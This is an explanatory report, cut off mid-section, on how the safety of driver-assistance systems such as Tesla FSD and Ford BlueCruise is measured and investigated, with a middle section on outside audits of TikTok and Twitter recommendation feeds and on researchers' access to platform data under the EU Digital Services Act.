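In May 2026 Reuters published an investigation of Tesla's safety claims. According to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*, the investigation drew on interviews with 11 traffic-safety researchers and nine former Tesla workers who had labelled driving footage. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised the findings in a June letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

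Their first objection is that Tesla compares different kinds of crash. Many crashes that require a tow don't set off an airbag. Suppose human drivers have 40 tow-away crashes per 100 million miles, and airbags go off in 16 of them. A fleet with 16 airbag crashes per 100 million miles would look 60% safer than human drivers if we compared it with their 40 tow-away crashes, even though its airbag crash rate is the same as theirs.

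A related problem with Tesla's method could widen the gap further. If a car hits a van and only the car needs towing, the US average includes both vehicles, whereas Tesla counts one of its own cars only if a restraint in that car deploys.

Tesla replies that it chose the closest of three government databases. About 72% of crashes in the broadest one involve only property damage, and another covers only fatal crashes. It also points out that drivers never report many crashes to the police, which would make the US average look too safe. But the senators say that federal data include a separate category for airbag crashes, and Tesla's reply about databases doesn't explain why it didn't use that category. Electrek reports that Tesla's method inflates its statistics by a factor of three. Dividing the eightfold advantage by three gives 2.7, which is much closer to the comparison within Tesla's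 fleet.

The second objection is that Tesla compares new cars with old ones. The average vehicle on North American roads is 12.6 years old, according to Tesla, and lacks many modern safety features. Tesla's manually driven cars with active safety features went about 2 million miles per airbag crash in 2025, three times Tesla's figure for the US average. Early Teslas without those features had two to three times as many airbag crashes per mile as the newer ones. Different cars, drivers and definitions of a crash can therefore account for a large part of the headline claim.

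Tesla answers that the comparison within its own fleet avoids most of these problems, and that the US average is only supporting evidence for the same conclusion. That is a reasonable defence of FSD but not a good reason to advertise the larger number. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Phil Koopman argued that the fine print of the November 2025 report undermined all of its headline claims. That seems fair for the comparison with the average American vehicle, but the 2025 figures for Tesla's own fleet are harder to dismiss.

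The senators also object to the five-second window. If a driver grabs the wheel eight seconds before impact because FSD has drifted towards a barrier, NHTSA receives a report but Tesla counts the crash as manual. Tesla says five seconds allows for the time people need to recognize a hazard and take over, and includes crashes where the system switches itself off just before impact. A longer window would add crashes to FSD's total, some of them unrelated to FSD. It would have to add about 370 to the 382 that Tesla counted to erase FSD's entire advantage in the 2025 data. Tesla could settle the question by publishing its crash rates for windows of 5, 10 and 30 seconds.

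Missing data are a more worrying problem for the worst crashes. Tesla counts collisions from data its cars transmit, and acknowledges that a poor phone signal or damaged equipment can prevent a car from sending anything. The senators say this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Tesla's figures for manual driving and FSD come from the same system, so both may miss a similar share of crashes, which would leave the ratio between them about right. But the US average comes from police reports, which don't depend on a car transmitting data.

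Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Tesla hides much of what it reports to NHTSA. Companies may ask to keep three fields confidential: the automation version, whether the car was being used in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Lambert found that Tesla had blacked out the written account in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. Fortune (2026) describes the same practice for Tesla's robotaxis. Lambert's team has had to identify fatal crashes by matching remaining details, such as the city, vehicle and time, to local news stories.

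The senators asked NHTSA why it allows this. The agency's chief counsel can reject a company's request for confidentiality. In its renewal notice a few weeks before the letter, NHTSA said that the law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, but that it would keep reviewing whether it could publish more. The senators also want companies to report miles driven, near misses and the data behind any public safety claim.

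### Police reports and insurance claims

Independent researchers usually can't tell whether partial automation was on during a crash, so they compare cars that have it with cars that don't. The Highway Loss Data Institute did this in 2021 with insurance claims. Among 2017–19 Nissan Rogues, those with forward collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than those without. Adding adaptive cruise control or Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction.

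Among 2013–17 BMWs and Minis, warning and braking were associated with a 13% reduction in the same kind of claim, and cars that also had adaptive cruise control showed a 25% reduction. The cruise control may not explain the larger reduction, because Cicchino found that those cars also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar and on some models worked at higher speeds. Adding partial automation made no significant difference.

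Insurance claims are seriously limited as evidence about partial automation because most come from places where drivers seldom use it. Interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles, and it prevented a fifth of the crashes they would otherwise have had in those miles, total crashes would fall by 10% × ½ × ⅕, or 1%, which an insurance study could easily miss.

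Cicchino therefore looked for the benefit where it should be largest, using police reports from 17 states. She kept only rear-end and lane-departure crashes and compared highways with slower roads. BMW's system made no significant difference to lane-departure crashes. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 44% fewer of them than Rogues without the technology. But this gap, like the one in rear-end crashes, was just as wide on slow roads, where the lane centering works only behind another vehicle. Better headlights or some other difference therefore probably explains much of it.

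This null result covers two early systems that required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. IIHS acknowledges that newer systems may be more effective, but the evidence on them is thin. Cicchino cites a 2022 study by Leslie and colleagues that compared GM cars with and without Super Cruise on highways and found no meaningful difference in crash risk. She also cites a 2024 analysis by Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's Autopilot figures for the amount of highway driving and found that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. There seems to be no comparable independent study of FSD, which drives on far more types of road than any of these systems.

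### Emergency braking

The evidence for crash avoidance is much stronger. Cicchino cites several studies, including a 2023 study by the PARTS partnership, which found that forward collision warning and emergency braking together cut rear-end crashes by up to 50%. Her own figure for the Rogue was 49%. These studies come from different groups and cover different cars, so one company's headlights or customers are unlikely to explain all the results. Crash avoidance is also easier to study, because a car that has it is nearly always using it.

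HLDI's March 2026 study found that cars with emergency braking alone had 13% fewer property damage claims, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*. The effect on rear-end crashes could be much larger, because the claims also cover car park scrapes and other accidents that forward braking doesn't address. If a quarter of the claims came from rear-end crashes and emergency braking prevented half of those, total claims would fall by 12.5%.

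Cars with a bundle of features had up to 39% fewer claims in the same study. The bundle included adaptive cruise control, pedestrian detection, lane departure prevention, automatic high beams and emergency braking in reverse, so the result doesn't show how much each feature contributed. IIHS found in 2022 that emergency braking reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% but worked less well at night. AAA's more recent tests found better performance in the dark, with large differences between car models.

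### How many miles would be enough

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and they are rare. In 2025 the United States had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles, by NHTSA's estimate. Suppose a new system has driven *m* hundred million miles without a death. If its true rate were 1.10, the chance of such a clean record would be:

chance of no deaths = e^(−1.10 × *m*)

This falls to 5% when 1.10 × *m* is about 3, so *m* is about 2.73. A system therefore needs about 273 million miles without a death before we can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below the national average. With one death, it needs about 431 million.

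The total distance driven with Tesla's FSD rose from 8.2 billion miles in February 2026 to nearly 12 billion in July, or roughly 750 million miles a month. At the national rate, that monthly mileage would produce about eight deaths, so the four fatal crashes that Tesla reported for July don't by themselves show that its systems are more or less dangerous than average. More miles won't fix the problems with this comparison. The reports may be incomplete, the mileage includes other countries but not Autopilot, and the national rate includes drunk drivers, motorcyclists and cars from the 1990s.

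Detecting a modest improvement takes much longer than ruling out an average record. If a system's true death rate were 20% below the national one, researchers would need about 13 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was lower at all. FSD would take about 17 months to cover that distance at its recent pace, and Tesla would probably have replaced the software several times by then.

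Airbag crashes are a useful measure because they are far more common. If the baseline is 20 per 100 million miles, researchers could detect a 20% reduction in about 720 million miles, or roughly a month of FSD driving. But the two outcomes may not improve together, because a system could prevent many ordinary collisions in town and still occasionally drive into a stopped truck at 70 mph.

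## Audits of feeds by outsiders

Outsiders have four main ways to study what a feed shows people. They can run artificial accounts, ask users to donate their records, capture real feeds in a browser, or read whatever code the company has published.

### Training artificial accounts

Researchers generally run a test-account audit in four steps:

1. They create accounts with no history and give each one its own device profile and an internet address in the country they want to study.
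2. They train each account by having it search for, watch or skip videos according to a fixed rule. For *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), bots interested in gaming, food or both watched about 500 videos a day, in sessions of varying length to avoid detection.
3. They check that the platform has picked up the interest. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts watched partisan channels, and the researchers then used TikTok's recommendations to work out what political leaning it had inferred.
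4. They compare what the accounts see. If two groups of accounts differ only in what they watched, a large difference between their feeds probably comes from that.

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) used such accounts to test how TikTok responds to signs of distress. The study ran 30 new American accounts for a week in January 2026. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half for phrases such as "depression help". Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day. A language model took about seven seconds to judge whether each video was about mental health, and the account then followed its rule.

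| Rule | Share of videos about mental health | Number a day, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Watch mental health videos for another 25 seconds and skip the rest | About 45% | 18 |
| Skip mental health videos and watch the rest for another 25 seconds | 11–13% | 4–5 |
| Watch everything for 6–8 seconds | 16–20% | 6–8 |

The wording of the search hardly affected these totals, but it changed the mix of supportive and potentially harmful videos. Among accounts that kept watching, those that had searched for help saw more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, and those that had expressed distress saw the reverse. Every group saw some potentially harmful videos. The most common kinds were relentlessly positive advice and encouragement to self-diagnose, but some videos concerned suicide or self-harm.

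The amounts of harmful material are less certain than the gap between 45% and 12%. When a person checked 100 of the videos, the language model had an F1 score of 77% for spotting mental health videos but only 65% for harmful ones. (F1 combines the share of flagged videos that were flagged correctly with the share of videos that should have been flagged and were.) If both shares were 65%, about a third of the videos labelled harmful would be harmless, and the model would miss about a third of the harmful ones. Such errors matter less for comparisons between accounts, since the same model labelled all the videos.

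Jamie and colleagues also conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on an account's feed, even if the account avoids the subject afterwards. Their design can't establish this, because every account made a mental health search. If some accounts had searched for recipes instead, a tenth of their videos might also have touched on coping or wellbeing.

Audits can go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests and found that the results had changed significantly in three years. The work took about nine person-months. The researchers also obtained TikTok's records on their test accounts, which suggested that in some tests the system may have ignored explicit actions such as likes. If so, those tests could not show how likes affect a real user's feed.

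### Donated records

Those researchers used a right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, that lets anyone ask a company for a copy of the data it holds on them. In a data donation study, volunteers request their file, remove anything they don't want to share and upload the rest, sometimes with survey answers. Researchers then look up the videos or posts in the file and check how closely each one resembles things the person had reacted to before.

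*AutoLike* (2025) summarizes an analysis of real TikTok users' records, which found that 30–50% of recommendations were personalized and that liking and following led to the most personalization. Jamie and colleagues, however, cite evidence that watch time is now the main influence on the feed, so their test accounts never liked anything. TikTok may have changed its system between the studies. But if TikTok discounts likes from test accounts, audits will make watch time look more important than it is.

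Donated records can cover months of a real person's activity, including low moments that a researcher might not think to script. But they don't show what the same person would have seen under a different ranking, so researchers can't use them to separate the feed's influence from the user's tastes. Volunteers may also be unrepresentative, because people with embarrassing histories are probably the least willing to share them. This is a serious problem for a study of extreme or distressing videos.

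### What Twitter amplified, and whether users wanted it

Browser capture can let researchers compare a person's ranked feed with a chronological one. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked feed while hiding the page from view. At the same moment, the researchers used Twitter's data service to collect the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

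Participants then rated all these tweets in random order. They said how angry or happy the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan the tweet was and how it affected their view of each side. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
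|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | – |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's opponents | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed. The last row is the most interesting because Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall but liked its political tweets less. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which people keep scrolling through things they don't value on reflection.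 Some participants might also have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy conflict.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each person had said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets gave a better result, though the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

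The study shows what the ranking selected and how people reacted immediately, but not whether their feelings lasted. Experiments by Guess and colleagues and by Gauthier and colleagues, which gave people different feeds for weeks or months, found no significant change in affective polarization. The study's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The comparison may also understate the ranking's influence, because people may have found some of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed.

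### Using published code to decide what to test

Researchers audit code by listing its components, tracing which ones run, and noting where the program depends on something the company has kept private, as Bekavac and Mayer did for X. Code is more useful when auditors combine it with another method. For example, if the code contains a penalty for posts like those a user has rejected, researchers can train matched accounts, press "not interested" on half of the accounts, and count the similar posts that follow. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a way to test TikTok's controls in its mobile app, whereas most earlier audits used the website. Some users suspect that TikTok's button does little. An audit could find a real effect that still leaves them dissatisfied, such as a drop from ten unwanted videos a day to eight, which is probably less than they expected.

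### Do feeds lead people down rabbit holes?

The evidence that recommendations narrow what people see is stronger than the evidence that they make it steadily more extreme. Researchers disagree about how much the software contributes to either effect.

The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from TikTok. According to Jamie and colleagues, *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* found that distinct filter bubbles can form within the first 200 videos. In their own audit, accounts that lingered on mental health videos got more of them for several days before the share levelled off. Although these accounts skipped everything else, more than half of the videos they saw were still about other subjects. In a preliminary finding of November 2026, the European Commission nevertheless considered TikTok's safeguards against rabbit holes inadequate.

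Early evidence about YouTube was more alarming than later evidence. According to *AutoLike*, an audit by Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) started from a few known radical channels and gathered related ones through keyword searches and recommendations. This method maps where recommendations could lead, but it doesn't show how many people follow them there. Milli and colleagues cite later studies which found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Liu and colleagues ran experiments on a copy of YouTube and detected no polarizing effect from increasingly extreme videos, though the sessions were short.

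Recommendations may be partly responsible even for what people watch through subscriptions, since they may have prompted people to subscribe. TikTok also gives users less choice than YouTube does. A YouTube viewer can pick from a list of titles, while a TikTok user swipes and gets whatever comes next. TikTok users still choose whether to watch a video to the end, but that choice is less deliberate than picking a title.

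Test accounts can exaggerate rabbit holes. A bot programmed to watch every video about sadness will do so for a week, while a person might lose interest, and it has no years of viewing history on other subjects to offset those views. It also needs seven seconds to classify a video, so it is worse at avoiding a subject than a person who swipes away at once. But a bot may also miss the worst cases, because it has no friends sending it videos, TikTok may not count its likes, and a week is short compared with a depression that lasts for months.

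Audits and studies of real users can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose 2% of people behaved like the audit accounts that lingered on mental health videos and saw 18 a day, while the rest behaved like the accounts that skipped them and saw 5. The average person would see about 5.3 a day. A study of 300 people's donated records would include only about six people who lingered, and might well conclude that rabbit holes are rare. That could be true, but on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, 2% is still millions of people.

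TikTok's logs could show how many people see sequences of permitted videos that become harmful through repetition, and how those viewers reached them. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok's 2025 risk report to the EU contains little information on this. In the report, TikTok supports its rating of the remaining risk with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules, which don't cover permitted videos.

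### Losing access to public data

Outsiders have also lost several ways of collecting data themselves. X (formerly Twitter) withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, the following year (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). Milli and colleagues had relied on Twitter's service for their chronological feeds. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) explains that YouTube's data service no longer supports the kind of audit that once made YouTube a favourite subject.

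Researchers can still run bots, but they have to get past CAPTCHAs and other bot detection. In September 2026 a British expert taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

### Asking for data under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two legal routes to data from services with more than 45 million EU users. For public data, such as posts anyone can see, they apply directly to the platform. For internal data, they have needed a regulator's approval since the process opened in late October 2025. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, sets out the requirements, and Mondaq describes the later stages:

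1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough.
2. The researcher applies to a national regulator, known as a Digital Services Coordinator. The application must show a link to a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, the source of funding and adequate data security. It must also show that the project needs the data to study systemic risks in the EU, and commit the researcher to publishing the results free of charge.
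3. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based makes the decision. This is usually the Irish regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).
4. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
5. The platform can ask for changes, and the two sides can go to mediation.
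6. The researcher gets access on agreed terms, which the regulator can withdraw if the researcher breaks them.

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none as of mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, which Bruns summarized in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

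Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the refusals, their own, in *If at first you don’t succeed*. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including internal moderation guidelines. They applied on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator turned them down on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven criteria. Some of the problems were easy to fix, such as proving that they worked at universities with documents in a language the regulator doesn't officially use. Others were more substantial, such as too little justification for the data and the period they asked for.

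Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this but note that they applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. A small research group may struggle to do that, especially since it needs a separate application for each platform it wants to compare.

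Access to public data has been more productive, partly because researchers and regulators have enforced it. This enforcement led to the Commission's first fine under the Act, against X. A Berlin court also ruled against X in a case brought by a research group, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. The court held that researchers have a right to public data and can enforce it in the courts of the country where they are based. But public posts don't show who saw them or in what order, so public data can't settle the dispute over rabbit holes.

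Internal data could include the results of platforms' own A/B tests, which researchers asked for when the EU was drafting the rules. If a platform has already tested a less repetitive feed on a million users, its records may be better evidence than data from any number of bots. But Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that the contracts for this data may prevent researchers from sharing it with anyone outside their team, including the reviewers who would normally check their work.

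## Investigations of crashes and vehicle defects

Two federal agencies investigate driver-assistance crashes in the United States. The NTSB tries to determine the "probable cause" of a particular crash, while NHTSA looks for defects that many vehicles share. If NHTSA finds a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, it can make the manufacturer recall the vehicles and fix them for free. A recall may involve only an over-the-air software update, so the owner doesn't have to take the car in for repair.

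### From complaint to recall

NHTSA's inquiry into FSD crashes in poor visibility shows how a defect investigation proceeds:

1. **Reports come in.** They can come from owners, carmakers, police or the media. In this case they included a fatal crash in November 2023, which Tesla reported to NHTSA in June 2024.
2. **NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation.** Investigators ask the company for data and look for similar cases. This one began in October 2024 with four crashes and covered about 2.4 million Teslas.
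3. **NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis.** This is a deeper technical study, which can give the agency grounds to seek a recall, as Transport Topics notes. NHTSA took this step in March 2026, when it had nine incidents. The inquiry now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.
4. **The company recalls the vehicles.** Most companies do this before NHTSA orders them to. A company that refuses can fight the order in court.
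5. **NHTSA checks the remedy.** If the problem seems to continue, the agency can open a "recall query" into whether the fix was adequate.

Three years after the fatal crash, the visibility inquiry has not reached the fourth stage. The latest public step appears to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2026 letter asking Tesla for more data.

The day after Tesla reported the fatal crash, it began work on an update to the software that detects poor camera visibility. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine incidents. Just Auto reports that NHTSA was also examining six more crashes that may be related.

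### San Antonio: a driver following directions

The NTSB's report on the two Ford BlueCruise crashes is the most detailed public account of how supervision of partial automation can fail. At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving from San Antonio towards Houston with BlueCruise in hands-free mode, following directions to a charging station. His Mach-E was traveling at 74.7 mph in the center lane, where the limit was 70. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane. The NTSB did not determine why, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit.

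The road was straight and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The Ford driver had a clear view of the spot for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at his speed. A woman in a Chevrolet ahead of him had noticed the Honda in time to change lanes.

BlueCruise alerted the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked at the center screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Every glance at the road restarted the system's five-second timer. The system rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

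None of the driver's looks at the screen lasted longer than two seconds, the maximum that NHTSA recommends in its design guidelines for in-car devices. The pattern was dangerous even though each glance was acceptable by itself. The NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. He told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention, and told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

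### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was using BlueCruise hands-free in another Mach-E on Interstate 95. She was driving about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Both men died. One was standing beside the cars and the other was getting out.

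This time the monitoring system recorded, with high confidence, that the driver was looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash. But the one picture saved by the cabin camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone. The system consistently recorded his gaze as "Front Windshield".

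Besides the phone, the driver's alcohol use and speed were part of the problem. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. Her speed cut the time she could have seen the Elantra from 7.9 seconds to about five. She may have had even less time, because a Hyundai Genesis had just swerved around the stopped cars and could have been blocking her view. Investigators couldn't tell whether it was, because the Ford's main BlueCruise recorder kept only two seconds of data from before the crash.

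It is therefore hard to say how much BlueCruise contributed. A drunk driver speeding through a work zone at 3 a.m. might well have crashed without any automation. But BlueCruise held the car at 27 mph over the limit and gave the driver no reason to put the phone down. Ford has a version of cruise control that follows speed limits, but BlueCruise didn't require it, and drivers could set that version to go up to 20 mph over the limit.

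### Why the brakes did not act

Both cars had automatic emergency braking switched on. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected saved nothing about the crash. The Philadelphia car did save a record:

| Time before impact | What the car registered |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | A moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and to the right, probably the Genesis |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | No vehicle |
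| 0.4 seconds | A stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0 out of 5 |
| 0.2 seconds or less | A request to warn the driver |

Emergency braking needs a confidence of 5. The camera never identified a threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds came from radar alone.

A lower confidence threshold would hardly have helped. If the car had braked at full force from 0.4 seconds before impact, it would have slowed by less than 7 mph. The more important failure was that the sensors had not detected the Elantra earlier.

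A buyer would not have learned about this weakness from safety ratings either. The Mach-E did well in emergency-braking tests with a stopped car, but American testers ran those at no more than 25 mph and Euro NCAP at no more than about 50 mph. Late braking can still save lives at higher speeds. The NTSB calculates that if the San Antonio car had begun braking hard 45 metres from the Honda, the impact would have been at about 39 mph instead of 74. A study of American crashes estimates that the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end impact is about 76% at the higher speed and under 1% at the lower one.

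### What the NTSB recommended and how Ford replied

In both cases, the NTSB put the driver's failure to respond first among the causes and traced it partly to overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing cause in San Antonio. In Philadelphia, it blamed the driver's speed and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run so far above the limit. It made six new recommendations:

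- Ford should make its monitoring add up short glances away and distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it.
- Ford should require emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on, and restrict speeding.
- NHTSA should require better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation.
- NHTSA should require those cars to record what the automation was doing.
- NHTSA should require them to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.
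- The Department of Transportation should issue design guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds.

Ford promised to consider the recommendations seriously. In a statement quoted by ArcaMax, the company also said that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol a key factor in both crashes. That account is generous to Ford, because in San Antonio the driver with alcohol in his blood was the one the Ford driver hit, and the NTSB ruled out intoxication of the Ford driver as a factor. BlueCruise did work as designed, but the NTSB criticized the design as inadequate. The board concluded that both crashes would have happened even with an updated version of BlueCruise, according to CBT News. NHTSA had three BlueCruise inquiries pending at the time.

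The NTSB's attempts to get better crash data show that a recommendation alone can achieve little. In 2017, after its first investigation of a fatal crash involving partial automation, it asked NHTSA to require cars to record what such systems were doing. In 2026 it closed that request as "unacceptable action" and issued a new one. Investigators and local police needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise was on in these two crashes.

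### Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA can treat a design as defective even when it works as intended. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars under the heading "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". The recall followed an inquiry that began in August 2021 and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which driver misuse seemed to play a part.

The remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, its main parts were extra checks on drivers who used Autopilot's steering feature outside controlled-access highways or near traffic lights and signs, and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention.

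In April 2024 NHTSA closed the original inquiry and opened a recall query, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the update worked. According to The Verge Today's *Tesla autopilot nhtsa investigation recall software fix*, the agency was concerned that some cars with the update had crashed, and that owners had to opt in to parts of it and could reverse some of the changes. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had left later Autopilot updates out of the recall.

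Crashes after an update don't prove that it failed, because even an excellent remedy would not prevent every crash. A stronger objection is that some settings are optional, and the drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot are probably also the least likely to choose stricter supervision. More than two and a half years later, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

### Red lights and oncoming lanes

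The drivers in the Ford crashes weren't watching the road. NHTSA's inquiry into traffic violations by FSD, opened in October 2025, raises the separate question of whether an attentive driver has time to stop the system from doing something unexpected. The agency started with 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths.

Most reports concerned one of two behaviours. In some, FSD drove through a red light, sometimes after coming to a complete stop. Six of these cases ended in crashes, four of them with injuries. In others, FSD moved into an oncoming lane, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. Some owners said the car gave no sign of what it was about to do.

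The time a driver has to intervene differs a lot between these cases. A car that sets off at a red light, accelerating at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, moves only about two metres in 1.5 seconds, so a driver who reacts in that time can probably still stop it. If FSD moves into the path of an oncoming car when both are doing 45 mph, the gap between them shrinks by about 60 metres in the same time, and better driver monitoring would do little to help.

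Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault rather than chance. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but this leaves open whether FSD would make the same mistake at a similar junction elsewhere.

| NHTSA inquiry into Tesla | Opened | Latest known status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the Autopilot recall worked | April 2024 | No published conclusion |
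| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | Engineering analysis since March 2026; more data requested in July |
| FSD and traffic violations | October 2025 | No published conclusion |
| Remote parking with Actually Smart Summon | Early 2025 | Closed in April 2026 |
| Unexpected braking | 2022 | Closed in July 2026 |

### Cases that went the other way

NHTSA can open an inquiry before it has found a defect, and some inquiries end without a recall. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) describes one such inquiry, into Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners move a parked Tesla with a phone app. NHTSA had about 100 crash reports, far more than the nine in the visibility inquiry, but the crashes were mostly low-speed bumps with minor damage and no injuries.

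In the unexpected-braking inquiry, Tesla owners had complained that their cars braked hard with nothing in the way, the opposite of the error in the Ford crashes. NHTSA closed the inquiry after years of investigation without demanding a recall, though this doesn't prove that the complaints were wrong.

A crash in Texas shows why investigators need the car's data as well as the driver's account. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, and NHTSA opened an inquiry, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). The NTSB found that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. Before that finding, the crash looked like strong evidence against Tesla's software. A software failure is now a much less likely explanation, though the finding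 doesn't explain why he pressed the pedal.

### Why cases do not give a rate

Investigators are good at finding out how a failure happened. No crash database would have shown that a 0.2-second glance could reset Ford's timer. A database that relied on the car's own attention rating would have listed the driver as attentive in both Ford crashes.

The NTSB's two investigations cannot show how often the same thing happens. The agency chose these crashes because people died in them, and it had no comparable record of trips on which BlueCruise drivers looked at the navigation screen and did not crash. It also could not rely on Ford for a full list of crashes. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported only 35 crashes involving partial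 automation to NHTSA, three of them fatal.

The visibility inquiry has the same limitation, because nobody has published the number of miles that FSD drives in poor visibility. FSD had covered about 8.2 billion miles by February 2026, so nine incidents would be roughly one per 900 million miles overall. If only one mile in a thousand involved glare or fog bad enough to matter, the rate in those conditions would be roughly one per 900,000 miles, and higher still if Tesla's records missed some crashes.

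NHTSA doesn't need a precise rate to act. If investigators can show that a car fails in a common situation and that the failure can kill, it would be hard to justify waiting for enough deaths to calculate a rate. A rate matters more for deciding whether the system as a whole makes driving safer.

### Is a software update an adequate remedy?

A large advantage of over-the-air updates is that nearly everyone gets them. By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the cars in the Autopilot recall (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The old Honda in the San Antonio crash, by contrast, still lacked an airbag repair four years after its January 2020 recall.

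But that percentage only measures how many cars received the remedy. Whether an update works depends on the kind of defect:

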